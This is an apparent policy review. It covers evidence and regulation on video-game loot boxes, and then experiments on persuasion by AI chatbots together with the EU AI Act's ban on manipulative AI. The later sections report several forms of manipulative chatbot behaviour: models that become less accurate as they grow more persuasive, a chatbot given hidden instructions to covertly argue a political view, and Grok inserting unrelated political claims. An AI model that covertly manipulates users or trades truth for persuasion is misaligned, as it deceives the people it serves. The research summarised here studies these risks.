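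Studies disagree about whether loot boxes are linked to lower wellbeing. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (Etchells, Morgan and Quintana, 2022) surveyed 2,728 people who had recently played games with loot boxes and found no link between spending and wellbeing. A later survey of 1,495 loot box buyers, *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, found lower wellbeing and more distress among some of them. The second survey measured "risky" engagement with loot boxes instead of money spent, which probably explains much of the difference. A person who has spent £50 may be able to afford it, but is likely to report distress if they feel out of control.

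### Do loot boxes cause the problems?

Loot boxes may lead to problem gambling, they may attract people who already have gambling problems, or loot box use and problem gambling may share a cause. A survey that questions people only once cannot distinguish between these explanations, as Zendle and Cairns acknowledged in 2018.

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared what players spent in Heroes of the Storm before and after its publisher removed loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent significantly less afterwards, and the more severe the problem, the larger the reduction. They could have switched to buying other things in the game, so this is evidence against the idea that they are careless with all their spending there. But in some analyses the reduction was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Players may also have spent less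 because they lost interest in the game once loot boxes were gone. The study could not show whether loot boxes had caused anyone's gambling problem, because it looked only at how people with such problems responded to the removal.

Following people over time gives better evidence about whether loot box use or gambling comes first. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark, psychologists at the University of British Columbia, reported in 2023 that young adults who did not gamble were more likely to have started six months later if they had been more involved with loot boxes. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, repeated the study with people aged 19 to 25, of whom 83 did not gamble at the start and 43 did. These groups are small. If a fifth of the non-gamblers took up gambling in six months, the comparison would depend on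 about 17 people.

Buying loot boxes before gambling does not prove that one causes the other. A teenager who likes risk can buy a loot box at 15 but cannot legally enter a casino for several years, so loot boxes would come first even if they had no influence. In October 2026 the French gambling regulator published a survey of 5,000 people aged 15 to 17, of whom 39% played gambling-style games. The survey could not prove that these games lead to gambling, according to Tupikova (2026), in *ANJ Study Finds 39% of French Teenagers Play Gambling Style Games*.

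A randomised experiment that gave teenagers loot boxes to see whether they became problem gamblers would be unethical, but one that removed loot boxes would be much easier to defend. Publishers already control what each account can buy, so they could switch loot boxes off for a random half of their players and compare the two groups' spending a year later. With the players' consent, researchers could also ask them about gambling. The obstacle is that only the companies can run such a trial.

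Zendle and Cairns argued in 2018 that there might be good reason to regulate loot boxes whether they cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. In the first case, a rule could prevent some of the problems. In the second, publishers are profiting from people's difficulties, and a rule could save those people money. This is a good argument for some rule, but the choice of rule depends on which explanation is right. A ban for children makes most sense if loot boxes cause gambling problems, while spending limits for adults make more sense if the boxes mainly attract existing problem gamblers. If those gamblers take their money to an online casino instead, neither measure will help them much.

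### Published odds in China and South Korea

China's Ministry of Culture has required companies to publish loot box odds since May 2017. A government can justify such a rule without evidence of addiction if it thinks buyers should know what they are paying for. Blizzard got around the rule that year by selling Chinese Overwatch players small amounts of in-game currency and adding loot boxes as a free gift.

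Most companies complied, at least formally. In a 2021 study, *Gaming the system*, Xiao and three colleagues examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in China. Of the 91 that sold loot boxes, 87 (95.6%) published their odds. But only five showed the odds automatically on the page where players bought the boxes. Players of the other 82 had to look for them, for instance on another screen or on the company's website, which made the odds less likely to put them off buying.

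That rate is still far above the rate in Belgium, where most top-earning games kept selling loot boxes despite the ban. Publishing odds costs a company little, while giving up loot boxes costs it a large part of its income. Chinese authorities can also withhold the licence a game needs for release, so publishers have a strong reason to stay on good terms with them.

Disclosure does not seem to have made loot boxes rarer. The share of top-earning games that sold them was 91% in China, 62% in Australia, and 59% and 77% in two British counts, according to PCI Registered Reports' *Has the “ban” of loot boxes eliminated them from Belgian mobile games?* (2022). The popular kinds of game differ between countries, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that publishers found disclosing the odds bad for business.

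The effect on players was probably small. In the survey of 879 Chinese players, 84.6% of loot box buyers had seen the odds, and 19.3% of those said they had spent less as a result. That is about one buyer in six, and people are not very reliable judges of what they would otherwise have spent. Published odds can also mislead players who take "1%" to mean that they will get the item within 100 boxes.

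South Korea relied on industry rules for years before making disclosure of loot box odds a legal duty on March 22, 2024. The Game Rating and Administration Committee monitors compliance and can have companies correct false or missing odds. A company that ignores a government order to correct them risks a fine of up to 20 million won (about $15,000), and those responsible face up to two years in prison.

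Two months earlier, the Korea Fair Trade Commission had imposed the country's largest penalty over odds, fining the publisher Nexon 11.6 billion won (about $9 million) under consumer law over the role-playing game MapleStory. Players bought "cubes" that gave their equipment random bonuses. Nexon had secretly lowered the odds of the most popular bonuses, in some cases to zero, and misled players about the change. Checking only whether a company publishes its odds, as Xiao and his colleagues did in China, would not reveal this. Players can detect false odds by pooling thousands of results, but a regulator with access to the game's code and records can do so much more reliably.

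A fine of 20 million won would matter little to a company of Nexon's size, so the disclosure law depends mainly on companies correcting their figures when told to. Consumer law, which carries the larger penalty, remains available for cases of deception.

Apple has required games in its App Store to publish loot box odds since December 2017. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues found that 64% of the top British iPhone games with loot boxes published the odds, compared with 95.6% in China, where the government requires it. The two requirements were much the same, so the gap suggests that companies take government rules more seriously than an app store's terms. An app store can remove a game, but it also earns a commission on every loot box the game sells.

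### Britain leaves protection to the industry

The British government called for evidence on loot boxes in September 2020. In its 2022 reply, it reported "robust evidence of an association with problem gambling", as quoted by Esports News UK, but no established causal relationship. It also decided that loot boxes fell outside the definition of gambling in the Gambling Act 2005. Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, thought it would be "premature" to legislate before trying stronger measures by the industry, according to PC Gamer's *UK Government's loot box inquiry says no changes to law*.

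Ministers therefore required proof of causation before they would legislate, but they asked for protections without it. They wanted companies to sell loot boxes to children only with a parent's approval, to give all players spending controls and clear information, and to give researchers better access to data. The case for protecting children rested less on gambling studies than on evidence that young people have weaker impulse control, are open to peer pressure and understand probability poorly. This argument is similar to Quebec's about advertising, and it does not depend on loot boxes causing gambling problems.

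Ukie, the British games industry's trade body, published 11 principles in July 2023. Companies were to prevent people under 18 from buying loot boxes without a parent's knowledge or consent, to disclose before download that a game contained them, to give clear odds and to have lenient refund policies. The last principle committed the industry to working with the government to measure whether the others worked. CMS's *Loot boxes*, a law firm's note, reports that ministers kept open the option of legislating, depending on how well companies followed the principles. The government's update, DCMS's *Loot boxes in video games*, welcomed the guidance for what it could achieve "if fully implemented". (DCMS is the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.)

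Companies largely ignored the parts that outsiders could check. Xiao and Mie Lange Lund examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Britain in the first half of 2024, and again from July to December, after the principles had taken effect. 5Rights Foundation's *Research reveals “non-existent” enforcement of industry-led standards on loot boxes*, a summary by a group that campaigns for children's rights online, gives the results:

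- 81 of the 100 games offered loot boxes;
- 19 of the 81 (23.5%) disclosed this in the App Store;
- 7 of the 81 (8.6%) consistently published their odds;
- none had an effective check on the player's age.

The 8.6% figure counts only games that disclosed odds consistently, which is a stricter test than the one behind the 64% figure for 2021, which counted games where any odds could be found. The difference between the two figures therefore does not mean that disclosure collapsed after 2021.

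The finding about age is also open to dispute. The industry relies mainly on parental controls in phones and consoles, which can block a child's purchases in every game at once, so a parent who has set them up has little need for an age check in each game. This is true only for families that use the controls and register the child's real age. Parental controls also do not excuse the missing odds and store notices, which a publisher can add whatever parents do.

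### The government's own evaluation

The government commissioned a separate evaluation of the principles in 2024 and published it on December 4, 2026, as *Understanding player experiences of loot box protections*. The consultancy PUBLIC managed the research, which ran from September 2024 to April 2025. Researchers surveyed 2,331 parents through an Ipsos polling panel and 2,493 children aged 11 to 17 through schools. They also studied 20 people's experiences of games more closely and played 20 popular games for two hours each. Xiao was a paid consultant on the project, so the evaluation is not fully independent of his own audits.

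The headline finding in DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) is that 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) gives the detail behind it. In the school survey, 1,127 children said that in the past year they had paid for loot boxes, other random rewards or premium currency, which players buy with real money. Of these children, 77.9% had used their own money. Because a child may spend premium currency on a costume chosen from a list, the share who paid for something random is probably below 45%.

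The researchers also used a convenience sample of schools they could reach, so the percentage may not hold for the whole country. *Lootboxes* (2026), the consultancy PUBLIC's own summary, nonetheless describes both surveys as representative.

Many parents know too little to give the informed permission that ministers want. About a third had never heard of loot boxes or the related currency, although 83.8% knew of some way to require an adult's approval for purchases. PUBLIC also reported that far fewer parents than children acknowledged the children's spending. Some of that gap may arise because the two surveys questioned different families, but children who pay with their own money can also easily do so without telling anyone.

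The test of the games was small but easier to interpret. Thirteen of the 20 games had paid loot boxes, eight of them on mobile phones. Of those eight, only two gave odds for every loot box the researchers found, and five had no in-game way to request a refund. Apple's store flagged random purchases for four of the eight, and Google's for six.

Most games gave odds only for a tier of items, such as "Legendary", and not for each item. Suppose the chance of getting a Legendary item is correctly published as 1%, and there are 20 equally likely Legendary items. The chance of getting a particular one is 0.05%, so a player who wants it will need to open 2,000 boxes on average, compared with 100 to get any Legendary item.

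The evaluation cannot show how much difference the principles made, because it included no survey from before they took effect and some of the children's spending in the past year may have happened before July 2024. It does give a reasonably clear picture of how far companies still were from the government's goal, and it agrees with the App Store audit on odds and store notices. By the standards applied to the other rules in this history, the disclosure parts of the principles have misfired, because they remain in force and most companies checked did not follow them.

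Ministers responded with another industry plan, which covers better tools for checking age, more awareness of the risks, clearer information, and duties to monitor and report progress. Ukie agreed to lead the work, and its chief executive, Nick Poole, said the industry shared the government's aim and that existing controls, spending limits and notices were already helping parents. The plan is due in late January 2027, and ministers will consider legislation if progress is too slow, according to Tupikova (2026), in *UK Loot Box Plan*.

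Ministers made a similar threat in 2022, and companies had little reason to fear it over the next four years. The new reporting duties could make the threat more credible if they produce regular compliance rates for named games. Otherwise, the government would again have to commission a study and wait for the results, which this time it published about 20 months after the fieldwork ended.

### The change in age ratings

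The rule most likely to affect publishers' decisions in 2026 came from PEGI, the age-rating system for games in most European countries. Since June, new games that sell random items have received a rating of at least 16. The change raised the rating of the football game EA Sports FC from 3 to 16. In October the Games Rating Authority, which handles PEGI ratings in Britain, began to re-rate digital games already on sale with a 3, 7 or 12 label.

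An age rating puts pressure on publishers because parents notice it in the shop and some parental controls block games by age. It is also easier to enforce than a principle about refunds, since assessors already question publishers about a game's content before release. But it doesn't stop a child who already owns the game from buying packs, and a parent who has bought a football game every year may well decide the label is a mistake. Nobody yet knows whether the change has reduced children's spending.

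### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which it announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies in every member state without the need for national laws. It covers much more than games, including deceptive website designs, influencer advertising and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that it also covers offline sales, which makes its title misleading.

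The draft puts loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs in one category, "paid-for variable reward systems". According to Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, companies could not sell minors these systems or items that give an advantage in play. Paid virtual currency would be off for minors until a parent approved it. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but the game would have to show which types of item a box might contain and the odds of each, and offer a simple way to switch the whole system off.

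Games would also have to show prices in real money. If a player pays €10 for 1,000 coins and gets 250 more as a promotion, the game would have to show the price of a 1,000-coin item as €10, not the €8 it would be if the free coins counted.

Letting adults switch off loot boxes fits the evidence from Heroes of the Storm, where problem gamblers spent less after the loot boxes were removed. But that game removed them for everyone, and a switch helps only people who use it. People who have lost control of their spending may be the least likely to switch loot boxes off, or the quickest to switch them back on. Keeping loot boxes off until an adult turns them on would protect more people but cost publishers more.

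The ban would apply when a game is directed at minors, or when the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18. Age ratings, account data and marketing could serve as evidence. The FTC failed to solve a similar problem in 1981 because every household watching a television programme saw the same commercials. An online game can treat each account differently, so it can refuse a sale to a 14-year-old and still sell to an adult on the same team.

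This works only if the company knows the player's age, and the draft would not require it to collect more personal data to find out. A publisher of a game for adults would therefore have some reason to avoid checking closely whether its players are minors. Courts may have to decide several cases before companies know how much evidence of a player's age they can ignore under the "reasonable certainty" test.

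The draft may also conflict with age ratings. Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, think that in practice it would treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as aimed at children. Petrov notes that this would clash with the new PEGI rule, which gives games that sell loot boxes a 16 rating. If the trade bodies are right, publishers would need an 18 rating to keep selling loot boxes. Companies might then seek an 18 rating for a harmless football game, and parents would learn less from the rating about violence and sex. The trade bodies may be too pessimistic, since a rating would be only one piece of evidence about whether a game is aimed at children.

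The Commission's main evidence for its proposal concerns unfair design in general. A study it published in 2022 found at least one "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, in 97% of the websites and apps most popular with European consumers. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC, relies on the same figure. In 2024 the Commission also estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The 97% figure measures how common these designs are, not their effects, and neither figure isolates loot boxes.

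Like the FTC in the 1970s, the Commission is basing its case on unfairness, so it does not have to show that loot boxes cause gambling problems. Its position is more secure than the FTC's was, because elected legislators will vote on the Act, whereas Congress objected to an agency deciding for itself what was unfair. But because the case is based on unfairness, research on loot boxes can neither establish nor refute most of it. The research is relevant mainly to whether a ban for minors is proportionate.

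The two trade bodies called the restrictions "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a joint statement reported by Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), and warned that they would mean "game over" for the European industry. The German trade association objected that the draft sets the same bans for six-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Most 17-year-olds understand what a loot box is, so this would be a good objection if the case for the bans depended on players' understanding. The gambling research gives it less support, because the early surveys found the strongest link with gambling among people aged 16 to 18. Fewer studies include children under 16, so the evidence is thinnest for the group that the public most wants to protect.

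Some objections concern gaps in the draft. It does not explain how a game with both adult and teenage players should handle purchases that players need to progress, or make clear whether switching off virtual currency would stop a child from spending coins already in the account. The rules could affect players outside Europe if publishers decide that a separate European version of a game is not worth keeping.

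BEUC supports the proposal and wants the European Parliament and the member states to resist attempts to weaken it. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power it would give the Commission to add to the list of banned digital practices without a new law, but argue that this power should also cover non-digital practices. The power would let officials respond when publishers invent a substitute for loot boxes, as Blizzard did in China.

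The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate a company itself and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Belgium has never had an enforcer with that much money or power over foreign publishers.

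## What experiments show about persuasion by AI

Unlike the first governments to restrict loot boxes, lawmakers considering persuasion by AI already have randomised experiments with tens of thousands of participants. A short conversation with a chatbot can change people's stated opinions, and by far more than subliminal messages did. There is much less evidence about the effect of conversations that people aren't paid to have.

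### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues. They then exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

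The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers simply told a model to be as persuasive as it could, opinion moved by 8.3 percentage points. Several changes increased the effect:

| Change | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
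| A second program that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The second program made a small, freely available model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so persuasive AI is not limited to the largest companies.

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Automated fact-checking, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of these changes would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, but that about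 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pushed to make more and more claims runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

Personal information added little, although many people fear messages tailored to each voter. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 people each debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended closer to their opponent's view were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. Against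 GPT-4 without the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The debate format may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by presenting many facts, and knowing the listener may matter more in a short message. The experiment was also much smaller, with 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, and the true figure behind its 81% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger British experiments are the better guide, and suggest that personalisation helps a little.

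### Voters

Rand and another group of colleagues tested chatbots around three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to promote either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. American opinions of Trump were probably more settled than Canadian or Polish opinions of the candidates there. In all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning candidates.

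*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) contrasts these results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the chatbot results measure changes in preference on a 100-point scale, not changes in vote choice. A Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24 on that scale will still vote for Trump, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides.

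*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared seven leading models with ordinary campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Among the models, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Chatbots may be better at weakening opinions than at strengthening them. In the preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but never more confident. In the American election experiment, however, people who talked to a chatbot on their own side came to favour their candidate slightly more, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

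### Debaters and canvassers

Salespeople and campaigners also change minds, so AI adds a new danger mainly if it does this better or more cheaply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

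The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The strongest human group, 56 competitive debaters including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

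The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' effect rose by one point, which could have been chance. The gap between the debaters and the AI closed only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' (about 50 words) and wait about a minute and a half before replying. Without these limits, it wrote almost 300 words within a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited.

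The AI's advantage therefore comes largely from the speed and volume of its writing, so it might be smaller in a spoken conversation. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders could not use prepared answers, as a real campaign would. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

### Opinions and conduct

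People can say they agree with a policy without being willing to spend time or money on it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave people a £1 bonus after a conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI gave 21p more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. People may be more careful with larger sums.

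In another pair of experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI that urged them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. A chatbot can therefore persuade opponents who still do not sign, or get supporters to sign without changing anyone's mind.

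The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinion and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 combinations of model and method in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Their evidence shows that an opinion survey cannot replace a measure of behavior, but not that the two are unrelated.

### How long the effects last

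After a month, about a third of the effect on American voters remained, as did between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 British experiments. The contest with debaters and canvassers had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

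An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants being polite to the researchers. But a campaign that reached people in spring would lose most of its effect by an autumn election unless it contacted them again. These follow-ups tested only one or two conversations on an issue, so they do not show whether frequent conversations would keep the effect from fading.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

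Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to discuss subjects that most would not have raised themselves. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion relies on such forced exposure. Outside a study, a chatbot must first get someone to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only 3% of voters have one, the average across all voters moves by 0.3 points.

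Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening;
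- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions;
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The hidden instructions allowed one or two sentences on the subject, at most once in a conversation.

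After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect was −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question may have been zero. On a more precise index of three questions, covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which only just passed a one-sided test of significance. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert effect was also smaller than the higher of Trappey's two estimates for subliminal advertising, 0.12.

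Covert persuasion failed partly because many people never received the arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had received an argument about basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never received one. The effect on those who did was also small. Velez and colleagues estimate it at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but their opinions did not change any more than other people's.

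The timing of the measurements favors the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, while many in the covert group had last encountered an argument days or weeks before. If the open effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so they did not measure how long either effect lasted.

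Hidden bias worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly took either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. Users who ask a chatbot about an election are in a similar position, but only about 0.7% of conversations on the service concerned the 2026 midterm elections.

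The covert group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. These reactions could limit a company that tried the same thing, especially since DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*).

The participants were not typical voters. The researchers invited 4.97 million people and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. About 52% of participants were Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states, and participants were more likely to have voted in 2024. All had agreed to use a new chatbot for money and knew they might see persuasive content. These differences make both the 1 and the 21 uncertain as estimates for the whole electorate, but they matter less for the gap between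 the two numbers, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

Some features of the experiment, such as the choice of subject and the payment for holding at least ten conversations a week, probably inflated the covert effect. But a company could go further by training a model to persuade or by slanting its answers on many subjects. The experiment is good evidence that a brief hidden instruction has little effect over eight weeks, but weaker evidence about a determined effort over several years.

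### Companion chatbots and influence campaigns

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, might be more persuasive because their users trust them, but there is little evidence on this. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some used chatbots that remembered earlier conversations or had information from a survey, and this personalisation affected how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves. The study tested advice-seeking rather than companionship, and five days is too short to show whether anyone comes to depend on a chatbot emotionally.

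Velez and colleagues found that participants trusted the service slightly more after four weeks of use. The covert effect was larger among those who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports, including a September 2026 Anthropic report on the misuse of its models, that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The incident showed how easily a chatbot can push a political claim to many users at once, and how quickly people notice when it does so crudely. Reports like these establish that AI systems delivered such messages, but not whether the messages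 changed anyone's mind, which is much harder to find out.

### Claims that remain untested

Several of the most common fears about AI persuasion go beyond the evidence, but researchers could test most of them:

- *AI persuasion can change election results.* The experiments measured preferences, intentions, donations and signatures, but not votes. A campaign could offer a chatbot to voters in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official results with those elsewhere. The trial would have to be very large. Even with a record of every person's vote, detecting a shift from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000 people in each group, and precinct totals would require more.
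- *Frequent conversations add up.* Researchers could assign people one, five or twenty open conversations on the same issue over several months and survey them half a year after the last. The result would show whether a campaign can keep renewing an effect that otherwise fades.
- *A long relationship makes a chatbot more persuasive.* Participants could use a chatbot for a year before either that chatbot or an unfamiliar one made the same argument to them. The difference would be the effect of familiarity.
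- *Emotional dependence makes people easier to manipulate.* Making people dependent on purpose would be unethical. A company could instead turn off features that encourage attachment, such as affectionate messages, for a random half of its existing users. Researchers could then compare the two halves' dependence, their contact with friends and their response to a harmless sales pitch.
- *A company could quietly shift the views of millions.* A stronger version of the covert experiment would use a model trained to persuade, slant its answers on many subjects and run for at least a year. It should also record how many users and outside auditors notice.
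- *Influence campaigns that use AI change minds.* A social media platform that finds such a campaign could hide its accounts from a random half of users while it investigates, then survey both halves. This would expose nobody to more propaganda than they would otherwise have seen.
- *Rival chatbots cancel each other out.* Voters in a real campaign hear from both sides, whereas most participants in these experiments heard from one. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot for one side, a chatbot for the other, or both in turn. If the effects cancel, the main danger would come from one side having much better access to AI than the other.

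## The EU ban on manipulative AI and other rules on AI persuasion

The EU banned some manipulative uses of AI before researchers had published most of the experiments on AI persuasion. The ban, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, has applied since February 2, 2025. Like EU broadcasting law, it covers "subliminal techniques", but it also requires evidence about their effects. An AI company breaks the ban only if its technique distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

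### How the text changed

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 named only subliminal techniques. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, gave the example of a talking toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021). Briefings that accompanied the proposal described an inaudible sound in a lorry cab that kept the driver on the road for longer than was safe. Both cases were hypothetical, and the toy was an odd example of a subliminal technique because a child would hear everything it said.

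The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, agreed on its version in December 2022. The European Parliament voted for a wider one in June 2023, and the final Act of 2024 closely follows Parliament's text.

| | Proposal, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Same as Parliament |
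| Distortion of behaviour | Must be the aim | Aim or effect | Aim or effect | Aim or effect |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Probability of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the changes as broadening the ban. The final text does cover more techniques than the 2021 proposal, and it adds financial harm and systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. But it also narrows the ban by requiring harm to be "significant", because the 2021 text covered any physical or psychological harm, however small. The Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, states that lawful advertising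 is not in itself manipulative and that psychological treatment with the patient's consent remains legal.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the ban, but they do not bind the courts. They describe stimuli too brief or subtle to notice as "traditionally known and prohibited" in media advertising, and a footnote cites the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which contains the broadcasting ban. Radel-Cormann's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025), a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, illustrates the link with the guidelines' example of words or images flashed during a video too quickly for the viewer to register, which is essentially what Vicary said he had done in 1957.

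The two laws would still treat that flash differently. A broadcaster that put "buy now" into a single frame of a commercial would be in breach whatever the viewers did. If an AI system put the same frame into a video on a shopping app, the authorities would also have to show that it was likely to distort decisions and do significant harm. Given the experimental evidence on subliminal messages, they would almost certainly be unable to show this.

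### Objections to the word "subliminal"

The 2021 draft drew criticism from two sides. Grady (2022) argued in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that lawmakers were reviving the scare started by Vicary's hoax. Grady noted that researchers disagreed about whether subliminal techniques worked and that EU law already prohibited them in broadcast advertising. People also differ in what they can perceive, so no single threshold separates a hidden stimulus from a visible one. Grady proposed instead that companies disclose the techniques, and that systems using them without disclosure have to pass tests and be monitored.

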